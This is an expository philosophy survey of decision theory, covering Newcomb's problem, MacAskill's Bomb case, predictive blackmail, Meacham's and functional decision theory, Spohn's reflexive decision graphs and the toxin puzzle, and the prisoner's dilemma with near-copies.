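One could repair the rule by changing the list of acts. If the drinker can only *try* to stay sober, and trying fails 90% of the time, then "go to the bar and try" scores worse than staying at home. Dai's framework allows the same repair, because a world-program can specify that the body sometimes drinks regardless of what the algorithm returns. But the repair requires deciding which failures happen to the agent and which are her own choices. If every foreseen failure counted as something that happens to her, an agent who expected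 to take both transparent boxes would plan around that too, and she would be back to sophisticated choice.

Ignoring what an agent would actually do can also make an option look worse than it is. In an example from Schwarz, an agent can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a room where she may take either a black box or a white box. A psychologist has worked out which she would take and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which she would take. By a causal calculation, the plans "right, then black" and "right, then white" are worth $5 each, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But the single act of going right is worth $10, because whichever box she then took would contain the money.

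The evidential version of Meacham's rule gets her the $10, because a strategy of taking the black box is evidence that the money is there. Under the causal version, she goes left if her initial credences date from after the psychologist's prediction.

### Bomb, blackmail and Newcomb's revenge

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the agent can see the bomb. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

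| | No bomb in the left box | Bomb in the left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | $0 | Burn slowly to death |
| Take right | −$100 | −$100 |

Evidential and causal decision theorists pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if the agent's decision function returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb.

Before the prediction, a plan to take the left box even after seeing a bomb in it carries a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning to death. A plan to take the right box almost always costs $100. The first plan is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. People accept far larger risks to save $100, such as when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. MacAskill would answer that, unlike the gambler, who has already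 lost, this agent can still avoid the loss.

Bomb is a problem for the evidential version of Meacham's rule, because a strategy of taking the left box is very strong evidence that there is no bomb in it. The causal version avoids this problem if the agent's initial credences date from after the predictor's death. Then no strategy can influence whether there is a bomb, so paying $100 when she sees one is better than burning.

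Dai pointed out in the comments on the essay that even the evidential verdict depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill leaves open. If it saw an empty left box, it took that box, whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. A bomb in the left box then means that the predictor made a mistake. Since the agent's willingness to face the bomb didn't affect the prediction, updateless decision theory also recommends paying.

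Schwarz gives a less deadly example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz finds this insane because the victim *is* being blackmailed, and not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He admits neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

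Both versions of Meacham's rule can give the same advice, though the causal version does so only if the agent's initial credences date from before the blackmailer's prediction. But the prediction has to be very accurate. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens only those he expects to pay. If he is wrong with probability e, a plan to pay costs (1 − e) · $1 on average and a plan to refuse costs e · $1,000,000. Refusing is better only if e is less than about one in a million.

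Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, groups Meacham's theory with functional decision theory and objects to both. In the case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a transparent box again holds $1,000, but the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game. Those who would one-box in the original get $1,000, and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

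Meacham's comprehensive strategies cover both games, so his rule has to weigh one against the other. Let n be the initial credence in facing Newcomb's problem and r the initial credence in facing the Revenge game, and suppose both demons are infallible. The evidential version scores the two dispositions as follows:

One-box in the original: n · 1,000,000 + r · 1,000

Two-box in the original: n · 1,000 + r · 1,001,000

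One-boxing is better only if n is more than about 1.001 times r. The agent's choice depends on how likely meeting the other demon seemed before she had any evidence, even if she is now facing Newcomb's boxes and is certain she will never meet that demon. Updateless decision theory has the same difficulty. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This reply helps if the prior already reflects what the world is like, but ur-priors are not based on any evidence about the world.

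### Objections that miss Meacham

Several other objections apply only to functional decision theory, because they concern what it means to suppose that a decision function returns a certain output. MacAskill points out that a predictor might not run anything like the agent's algorithm. The predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory would then presumably treat the connection between the agent's choice and the prediction as a mere statistical correlation, and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

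The evidential version of Meacham's rule can use such correlations. Suppose that there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, that 60% of the Scots and 40% of the English take one box, and that the predictor gives the million to every Scot and to none of the English. If the agent's initial credences leave her nationality open, the strategy of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. The disadvantage is that the evidential version also relies on the smoking gene's correlations.

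MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative". Whether a simulation is running the agent's algorithm could depend on interpretation in the same way. Meacham doesn't need to settle this, because his formulas refer only to what the agent does.

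Meacham also avoids asking anyone to suppose something mathematically impossible, because his strategies are ordinary propositions that could be true. If a function in fact returns "two boxes", it is mathematically false that it returns "one box", and Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which could be true.

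Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, he would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so under the theory he should have children. Under Meacham's rule, he instead supposes that he himself follows a certain strategy. On a natural reading, this already implies that he exists, so having children gains him nothing.

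### Judging acts and judging plans

Greene answers more directly than Meacham why anyone should judge by earlier credences. Greene treats decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. An experimenter changes one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing can't influence, and sees what happens. If she changes the agent's act, the prediction stays fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whether or not the boxes are transparent. If she changes the agent's decision theory, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theories recommend taking one box earn about $1 million.

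Greene calls theories designed to do well in the second kind of experiment "success-first", and counts Meacham's among them. The argument for this approach is that if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the rational ones to do worse. Greene excludes games that reward or punish people for holding a particular theory. Newcomb's Revenge is still admissible, because its demon responds to how people would choose, whatever their theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible experiment.

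Perhaps the two sides don't disagree if they are running different experiments, and MacAskill suggests something like this. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but good players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, causal decision theory could be the standard for right acts without being the best procedure for an agent to follow. MacAskill would apply it separately to acts, characters and rules, so paying a blackmailer can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz says that a rational agent might bind herself in advance to take one box, but that she would then be carrying out a plan and no longer deciding anything.

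This reconciliation doesn't fit Meacham's view. He presents decision theory as an account of which acts an agent ought to perform, and says explicitly that it is not an account of how she ought to reason. If she sees that the transparent box is full, she ought to take both boxes according to the standard theories but only one according to the evidential version of his rule, so she can't follow both.

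Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes keeping the advice but dropping the claim that it is rational. Nearly everyone agrees that committing in advance to refuse a predictive blackmailer would be wise. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. People who make this commitment will behave like followers of functional decision theory. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps, admits to wanting to live, and takes the bomb out of loyalty to a past self.

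Schmied thus concedes the present-credences objection and offers another motive for the act. But only people who have made the commitment have this motive, which is the same limitation Greene found in McClennen's resolute choice. Meacham's rule avoids this limitation but implies that it is rational to burn. Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as final either, and thinks that such acts really are correct but that defending them requires metaphysics.

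Demski rejects the idea that acts and plans have separate standards. In reply to MacAskill, he argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and that the agents should be judged by the probabilities in that account. The description of Bomb includes such probabilities, and they imply that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb.

Demski has since developed this on LessWrong into a contrast between advising an agent and designing one. An adviser starts from what the agent now believes and can do, while a designer considers how each way of choosing would fare across the whole problem, including the situations it would lead to or prevent. Demski argues that even an adviser should consider the whole problem, because an agent is a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, much as an animal's organs do. When an earlier self pays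 $10,000 for a device to restrain a later self who wants the same money, the adviser has set parts of one agent against each other.

The argument assumes that the earlier and later selves have the same purpose. Both want money, but the later self may want it only in the world that turned out to be actual. Demski accepts that there could be such an agent and that it could reasonably refuse to pay Omega. Demski also sees it as a real disadvantage that updateless agents need a prior, while evidential and causal agents can manage with their current beliefs.

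### Caring about one's actual situation

Dai argues in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a version of MacAskill's argument succeeds for human beings. Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Someone who sees a bomb then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she has chosen, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking the left box will kill her. So if she cares only about what happens to *her*, she should take the right box.

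Updateless decision theory can't give her this advice, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". It treats her as caring equally about everyone who is running her algorithm. Dai thought this might be a defect in a theory for people, who plausibly have such self-centred values, but not in one for AI systems, whose designers needn't build these values in.

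Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that taking the right box was now rational given her values. Dai didn't know how to reply to her without showing that her values were mistaken.

Meacham's two formulas give different results for a related kind of partiality. Suppose that, after Omega's coin lands tails, an agent stops caring what would have happened on heads. The second formula uses her current utilities, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum, the strategy of paying scores $50 less than refusing, and she keeps her money. The first uses her initial utilities, from when she still cared about both outcomes, so she pays.

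## Spohn: the decision as a common cause of prediction and action

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that an agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem without acting on credences she has given up. She uses her present beliefs, but she needs a fuller picture of what causes what. Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, and had accepted the usual reply to the argument from riches, that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. That reply later came to sound self-pitying to him. He now argues that causal decision theorists can keep their theory and get the million too. His argument depends on separating a decision from the act it leads to. A decision comes before the act and can have other effects, and the prediction might be one of them.

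### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his point is clearest in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she has formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device called a cerebroscope reads her intention, so she can't pretend. If it detects the intention, she gets the money whether or not she drinks. The $10,000 would be worth a few hours of sickness. But by noon the reading will be over, and she will have no reason to drink. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could intend to drink.

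Spohn represents such problems with causal graphs, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. An ordinary decision graph contains only the agent's acts and the events around them. For the toxin puzzle it has two unconnected parts:

```
drinking → how she feels
reading  → reward
```

Suppose the sickness is as bad as losing $500, and let r be her credence that the reading shows the intention to drink. Drinking is worth 10,000r − 500 and not drinking is worth 10,000r, so she should not drink, whatever r is.

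This graph leaves out the intention, so Spohn adds a third kind of variable, the *decision node*. It stands for the agent's whole state of belief and desire, ending in an intention to act in a certain way. Most of the literature uses "decision node" for the act itself, and he thinks this has hidden the difference between the decision and the act. He calls a graph with separate decision nodes a *reflexive decision graph*, because the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own acts.

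What the reflexive graph looks like depends on when she decides. If she makes up her mind only at noon, her decision comes too late to affect the reading, and she should decide not to drink. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight, and an early decision has two effects:

```
           ┌→ drinking → how she feels
decision ──┤
           └→ reading  → reward
```

If the cerebroscope is perfectly reliable, a decision to drink is worth $10,000 − $500 = $9,500, and a decision not to drink is worth $0. She decides to drink, and at noon she empties the glass without further thought.

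She would get the full $10,000 if she decided to drink and then didn't. Spohn's definition of being decided rules this out. Someone who is decided intends to keep to her decision, won't reconsider it, and doesn't even entertain the thought that she might. If she plans to look at the matter again at noon, she has not yet decided, and the cerebroscope will show it. In *Dependency Equilibria*, an earlier treatment of both puzzles, Spohn acknowledges how much this idea owes to resolute choice.

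Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, sees the same similarity between the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks both puzzles show that a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Spohn's early decider doesn't face this problem, because she doesn't ask at noon whether drinking is worthwhile. An onlooker could still ask, and would find that drinking at noon is as bad for her as losing $500 and brings her no benefit.

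### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

The ordinary graph for Newcomb's problem has two arrows, both leading to the money:

```
act        → money
prediction → money
```

The act has no causal influence on the prediction, so the expected values are the usual causal ones, 1,000,000p for one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for both, where p is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The predictor's record of success doesn't enter the calculation. Spohn points out that the prediction doesn't have to come first for this calculation to hold. It requires only that the act not influence the prediction, which is easier to see when the prediction is in the past.

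The record still needs an explanation. Act and prediction agree 99 times in a hundred, and neither causes the other. By a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, a correlation of this kind must come from a common cause. Ellery Eells, whose defence of evidential decision theory led him to take both boxes, placed the common cause somewhere behind the decision:

```
                ┌→ decision → act → money
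earlier cause ──┤
                └→ prediction → money
```

The earlier cause, which may remain obscure, might be a trait of character or a feature of the agent's brain, but it can influence the act only through the decision. Eells therefore argues that an agent who knows her own mind learns nothing more about the prediction from her act and should take both boxes. Spohn finds this reasoning convincing for Eells's graph.

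His own suggestion, which he calls "shamefully simple", is that the decision itself is the common cause:

```
           ┌→ act        → money
decision ──┤
           └→ prediction → money
```

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a decision to take one box is worth $990,000 and a decision to take both is worth $11,000. The agent decides on one box, and when she stands in front of the boxes she simply takes it.

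Spohn supports this with three stories about smoking. Schwarz's figures fit all three: smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the risk of cancer is either 80% or 20%.

- Smoking causes cancer, as it does in the real world, so nobody should smoke.
- As in the familiar example, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone with the desire should smoke. This story has the structure of Eells's graph.
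- The desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Desiring and smoking is worth 1 − 8 = −7, and doing neither is worth −2. This story has the structure of Spohn's graph.

Spohn concludes that in the last story a rational person would not smoke and would not even want to. But for someone who already has the desire, the risk is 80% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth −7 to her and abstaining −8, so she does better to smoke. She should have avoided the desire, assuming that people can get rid of a desire by seeing that it harms them. Spohn's advice about *smoking* is right only if the desire and the act cannot be separated.

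### Taking the decision out of the graph

Standard decision models have no decision nodes. Spohn wants to show that such a model also recommends taking one box if one derives it correctly from the reflexive graph. He spends much of the paper working out this derivation.

Spohn begins with two principles that he takes to define his kind of causal decision theory. The first, "no probabilities for acts", is that a model for making a decision must not contain credences about what the agent will decide to do. She may well believe that she will take one box, but she infers this from her intention, so it can't be one of her reasons for forming the intention. Arntzenius's theory, by contrast, uses such credences, since Paul had to adjust his credence in pushing the button until it reached 10/99. The second principle, "acts are exogenous", is that no arrow in a decision graph leads into an act. This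 follows from the first principle, because a model that showed a cause of the act would have to include the probability of the act given that cause.

Reflexive graphs seem to violate both principles, since in them a decision causes the act. Spohn uses them anyway for two reasons. First, agents make plans, and a plan makes acts depend on something else. Suppose Spohn has lost his glasses. The ideal plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can respond only to what she knows, so a plan she can carry out makes each act depend on her state of mind at the time, which a decision node represents. Second, people can explain and predict their own acts from their beliefs and desires, as they do with everyone else's.

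In a reflexive graph, each act has exactly one direct cause, a decision. The graph represents the agent's own view, and an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. A person may still in fact decide twice about the same thing, like the fiancée in Spohn's example who sincerely promises to marry and has changed her mind a fortnight later. One decision may settle several acts and may come long before them. It may also have effects that are not acts, and Spohn says that his whole argument depends on this possibility. The possibility is plausible, since people often reveal their intentions through their faces and gestures before they act.

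To get back to an ordinary graph, Spohn combines two operations into what he calls a *truncated reduction*.

*Reduction* removes a variable and adds arrows to replace the connections that ran through it. Removing C from a chain A → C → B leaves A → B. If C was a common cause of A and B, removing it leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. A third, rarer case does not arise here. An arrow in the reduced graph may therefore reflect only a common cause that the graph no longer shows. Spohn proved that a reduced graph contains every arrow that the agent's credences about the remaining variables require.

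*Truncation* deletes every arrow that leads into an act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses this operation to turn an observer's model into an agent's. An observer finds the probability of a whole course of events by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For the graph with the early decision, leaving out the money, this gives

Cr(decision, act, prediction) = Cr(decision) · Cr(act | decision) · Cr(prediction | decision)

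An agent who is about to set the act herself drops the factor for the act, Cr(act | decision), and keeps the rest.

These operations defeat Spohn's purpose when applied unchanged to Newcomb's problem. The decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and the prediction comes before the act. Removing the decision therefore leaves an arrow from the prediction to the act. Truncation deletes this arrow because it leads into an act. The result is the ordinary graph, in which taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

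Spohn avoids this result by stipulating that, when the variable removed is the agent's decision, all new arrows between the act and the decision's other effects must start at the act, even if those effects happened first. The arrow then runs from the act back to the prediction. Truncation leaves this arrow in place because it removes only arrows that lead into the act.

| Rule for removing the decision | Arrow that survives truncation | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
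|---|---|---|---|
| The general rule (earlier to later) | None | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Spohn's stipulation (from the act) | Act → prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Spohn's argument for one-boxing in the ordinary model depends on this stipulation. He denies that it introduces backward causation, which he considers absurd. The arrow to the prediction is a "shadow" of the common cause, and every arrow in the full graph runs forward in time.

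Spohn defends the stipulation by comparing Newcomb's problem with the story in which the desire to smoke causes cancer. In that story the cancer comes after the smoking, so the general rule draws an arrow from smoking to cancer, and truncation leaves that arrow in place. In Newcomb's problem the general rule loses the connection only because the prediction comes before the act. Spohn sees no reason why the date should matter, since the common cause plays the same role in both cases. To treat them alike and keep the information about the common cause, he has to start the arrow at the act in both.

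Spohn is right that the general rule treats early and late effects differently. But reversing the order of the two operations also removes the difference. If one truncates first, the arrow from the decision to the act disappears, so the decision is no longer a common cause of the act and anything else. Removing the decision afterwards adds no arrow between the act and the decision's other effects, early or late. This procedure treats early and late effects alike, but it recommends taking both boxes and discards the correlation that Spohn wants to keep. The original dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers was over whether an agent should use that correlation when she chooses, so a demand for equal treatment of early and late effects can't settle it.

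### Is it still causal decision theory?

Spohn knows that the backward arrow makes him look like an evidential decision theorist. He replies that he uses the correlation between act and prediction in one special case, where the agent's own decision produces it. Otherwise he ignores correlations that don't reflect the act's influence, so he advises the person with the smoking gene to smoke. He also argues that taking both boxes can't define causal decision theory, because Eells endorsed taking both boxes and his theory counts as evidential.

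His advice does differ from that of both standard theories:

| Case | Evidential theory, without Eells's addition | Ordinary causal theory | Spohn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, early decision causes the prediction | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Newcomb, obscure cause behind the decision | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Gene causes cancer and the desire to smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
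| Desire to smoke causes cancer | Abstain | Smoke, once the desire is there | Abstain, and don't desire |

The label is harder to defend under a precise definition of causal decision theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines causal decision theorists as agents who choose the act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that an outside intervention sets the act. The intervention changes only what lies downstream of the act. In the story about the gene, making someone smoke doesn't give her the gene. In Spohn's reflexive graph, the prediction lies downstream of the decision but not of the act, so making the agent take both boxes doesn't change the prediction, and she gains $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected utility only if the intervention sets the *decision*.

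The expected payoffs for each combination of decision and act show what is at stake:

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She had decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| She had decided on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The ordinary causal theorist compares payoffs within a row, because the act can't change the decision behind it. In either row, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Spohn compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, because he thinks an agent who has really decided will do what she decided. He could add that an agent can set her own act only by deciding, so she couldn't carry out an intervention that bypasses the decision.

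That is reasonable for an agent who decides before the prediction. Few causal theorists would object, since they already think that a person who can still influence the predictor should become a one-boxer. But then the calculation evaluates this earlier decision, and she has nothing left to choose in front of the boxes. If she can still choose there, her earlier decision is in the past, like the prediction, and by ordinary causal reasoning she should compare only the outcomes in her row, where the prediction is fixed.

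Schwarz describes a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that makes the same point differently. They suggest that evidential and causal theorists both use conditional probabilities, and differ only over whether an agent should regard her act as an intervention. If she does, the correlation between taking one box and finding the million disappears. Spohn considers his own account from the 1970s very close to theirs, so his later stipulation restores a correlation that his earlier theory removed. An agent might also be unsure whether she is intervening. In *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Stern argues that the most natural way to extend Meek and Glymour's framework to such agents fails, and proposes another. Spohn's one-boxer is an extreme case, because if she merely carries out what she settled long before, she isn't intervening on her act at all.

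### Deciding before hearing of the problem

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but nobody asks for one in Newcomb's problem. The agent typically first hears about the boxes when they are already in front of her and only then starts to think, so her decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction.

Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. The agent may *start deliberating* late without deciding late. Perhaps her rationality committed her to one box all along, and she discovers this when she thinks about it. The predictor could have noticed her consistent rationality beforehand and drawn the right conclusion. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed on a question one has never considered, and that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem. He insists that it is the only weak part, and that it doesn't affect the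 toxin puzzle. He says reflection often reveals that one's mind was already made up, just as most people already believe that there are no polar bears in the wild in Africa, though they have never asked themselves about it.

The comparison fits some decisions better than others. Anyone who knows where polar bears live can say so at once, but people think about Newcomb's problem for years and change their minds, as Spohn did. A predictor who had examined him in the 1980s would have found a convinced two-boxer and left the opaque box empty. His later reflection changed his commitment rather than merely revealing it.

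Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that a latent commitment clashes with the ordinary belief that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, participants get ample time, pencil and paper after the predictor has filled the boxes, and they are free to change their minds. Neal considers this time essential because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, and the evidential and causal theories might then no longer disagree. Neal in effect accepts Spohn's conditional claim, that there can be causal grounds for taking one box if the decision is made early enough, but denies that the condition holds in Newcomb's problem.

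Spohn might answer that the predictor's success shows that reconsidering seldom leads to a surprise. But an agent can be predictable without having decided. For example, a teacher who knows that a pupil forgets to carry the one can often predict the pupil's answer to a sum the pupil has not yet seen. The pupil hasn't settled on an answer, so the teacher relies on the habit that will later produce it. A predictor who works this way responds to a cause of the decision. The situation then has Eells's graph, and by Spohn's own reasoning the agent should take both boxes.

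Spohn's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story doesn't specify. An agent who is unsure could weight the two graphs by her credences. Under the graph with the early decision, Spohn's calculation puts one box ahead by $979,000. Under Eells's graph, both boxes are ahead by $1,000. If k is her credence in the early decision, one box is better when

k · 979,000 > (1 − k) · 1,000

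which means when k is above about one in a thousand. Even a far-fetched hypothesis about latent commitments would be enough, but only for someone who already accepts Spohn's way of valuing acts under it. For a theorist who compares payoffs within a row, both boxes are better by $1,000 under either graph, and k makes no difference.

Timing also limits the argument, because a decision can't cause a prediction made before the agent was born. In such a case Spohn has no reflexive graph of the right shape, and the agent should take both boxes. She should also take both under the causal version of Meacham's theory when her initial credences date from after the prediction.

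### Amendments and alternatives

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept Spohn's conclusion and try to repair the weak part of his argument. They treat a decision as a process extended over time, like a golf swing. A golfer can't hit the ball well without following through, because the two halves of a swing are not independent. An injured golfer who stopped swinging at contact, reasoning that the follow-through can't affect a ball in flight, would hit one bad shot after another. They think the agent's beliefs and intentions are connected over time in a similar way, because she is rational. They offer Spohn a "friendly amendment" by which the common cause is the first stage of the process that ends with her taking one box or two. She need not have completed her decision before the prediction, so she may still reflect afterwards and even change her mind several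 times.

The amendment removes the odd early decision but brings back the problem that the early decision solved. Viger and colleagues explain that Spohn placed the decision at the time of the prediction to escape Eells's argument, which applies if the common cause lies further back than the intention. They answer that the process of deciding has no break at which the agent could separate her finished intention from what came before. In their opening story, however, an oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, correctly predicts that she will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. Being a philosophy student is a background fact that influences the decision, and it seems a stretch to call it the first stage of deciding.

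Viger and colleagues also give up more of causal decision theory than Spohn does. They deny that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If she had taken both, they argue, she would have had to be a different sort of person beforehand, and the predictor would have left out the million. Causal theorists usually hold the past fixed when they ask what would have happened. Viger and colleagues drop that assumption for this problem, which allows them to recommend one box even when the predictor acted in the remote past. They still give causes a role. If the contestant falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never examined takes her place, they hold that the friend should take both boxes, because nothing about the friend influenced the prediction, and Spohn's graphs give the same result.

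Roland Poellinger, in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), replied to Spohn with a graph that needs no early decision. Poellinger adds epistemic contours to a causal graph, which are links that carry knowledge but have no causal direction. One contour joins the act to the prediction and represents what the agent knows about the predictor's reliability. When she sets her act, she cuts the causal arrows into it but keeps the contour, so taking one box goes with a full box. Poellinger openly assumes this connection between act and prediction, whereas Spohn tries to derive it from a common cause. Poellinger also needs a principled way to decide which correlations count as contours. If the correlation between smoking and the gene counted as one, the agent would have to give up smoking, even though smoking is harmless in that example.

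A causal theorist can also justify taking one box without stipulating that any arrow survives. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would be possible only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks each equally likely and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. Taking one box then has an expected gain of half a million dollars and an expected loss of $500. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns and is right much less often. Spohn's early decision would work with either kind of predictor, as long as it came early enough for the predictor to detect.

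### When there is more than one decision

Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each involve a single decision about a single act. Once Spohn has removed the decision from the graph, he needs only the usual rule of maximising expected utility. A complete theory would also need a rule for agents who foresee several decisions. Spohn writes of that rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

Spohn sketches a procedure in which the agent works backwards from the last decision, as in sophisticated choice, finding the best act for each state of mind she might then be in. But she can also settle a whole course of action in one decision, somewhat as in resolute choice. The procedure lacks a way to weigh her different states of mind against one another. She may expect to learn or forget something, or to want different things, so the act that looks best now may not look best later.

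Spohn continued working on this problem in *Reflexive Rationality*, a research project that ran from 2011 to 2016 and considered an agent whose beliefs and desires may change in any way at all. In a later grant proposal, *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he still calls the missing rule the "central problem". He objects that existing approaches split a person into stages that each pursue their own interest. His remedy is to have the agent rank her possible points of view. She will usually consider herself better placed to judge after learning something, and worse placed after forgetting something or being brainwashed. He thinks he now knows how to make this precise, but the proposal doesn't give the formula.

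Such a ranking might not favour the early decision that his solution to Newcomb's problem needs. If learning puts an agent in a better position to judge, then she is better placed at noon, when she knows what the cerebroscope showed, than she was the night before, and by noon she has no reason to drink. The project that grew out of the proposal, described on the University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* page, treats the choice between committing early and deciding as late as possible as a decision in its own right. An agent can make that choice if she hears the scientist's offer in the evening, but not if she first hears of Newcomb's boxes when they are already in front of her.

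## What the rules say when several agents choose

Spohn's missing rule was for one person who will make several decisions. A similar problem arises when several people make one decision each, and the best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question Ann and Bob in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by testifying against the other. With Ann's payoff first, the results are:

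| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann and Bob are selfish strangers, so Ann thinks her choice has no bearing on Bob's. If her credence that he will cooperate is q, cooperating is worth 2q to her and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. Bob reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that both should defect.

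They disagree when Ann and Bob are so alike that each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Let c be the probability that Bob chooses the same act as Ann, whichever she chooses. The evidential values are:

Cooperate: c · 2 + (1 − c) · 0 = 2c

Defect: (1 − c) · 3 + c · 1 = 3 − 2c

Cooperating is better if c is above 3/4. For near-copies who match 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.98 and defecting is worth 1.02. A causal agent still defects, because she can't influence what her near-copy does. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) describes the dilemma as a two-sided Newcomb's problem, in which each prisoner is also the other's predictor.

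### From deliberation to Nash equilibrium

Game theorists usually expect rational players to play their parts in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of decisions in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) tried to derive the game theorists' requirement from his own decision theory.

His idea is that a player should treat the other players as she treats any other uncertain state of the world. She starts with credences about what everyone will do, herself included, and adjusts them until none of her acts beats the status quo. This alone doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, so Arntzenius adds some assumptions:

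- All players start with the same credences about everyone's acts.
- These credences treat the acts as uncorrelated, so the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities of the separate acts.
- Every player is a deliberational decision theorist, knows the others' rules for adjusting credences, and applies each player's rule to her credences about that player's acts.

Each player can then work through everyone's deliberation and get the same result. When the process stops, no player has an act that beats the status quo, given independent credences about what the others will do, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Arntzenius refers to Skyrms for the full proof and calls the assumptions strong.

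Arntzenius doesn't work through a prisoner's dilemma, but the calculation is short. Let x be the shared credence that Ann will cooperate and y the credence that Bob will. Ann's status quo is worth 1 + 2y − x, so defecting is worth x more. Nash's rule then changes x to x/(1 + x). From a start of 1/2, x falls to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, approaching 0 without reaching it. y falls in the same way, and the only equilibrium is certainty that both will defect. Arntzenius notes that the players may use causal or evidential utilities here, since they regard their acts as uncorrelated.

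Near-copies break the second assumption, so the derivation doesn't cover them. But the causal version of Arntzenius's theory, which he advocates, still has them defect, because defecting remains better by 1 however closely y follows x. He also defines an evidential version, whose followers end up certain of cooperating if c stays at 0.99 throughout deliberation.

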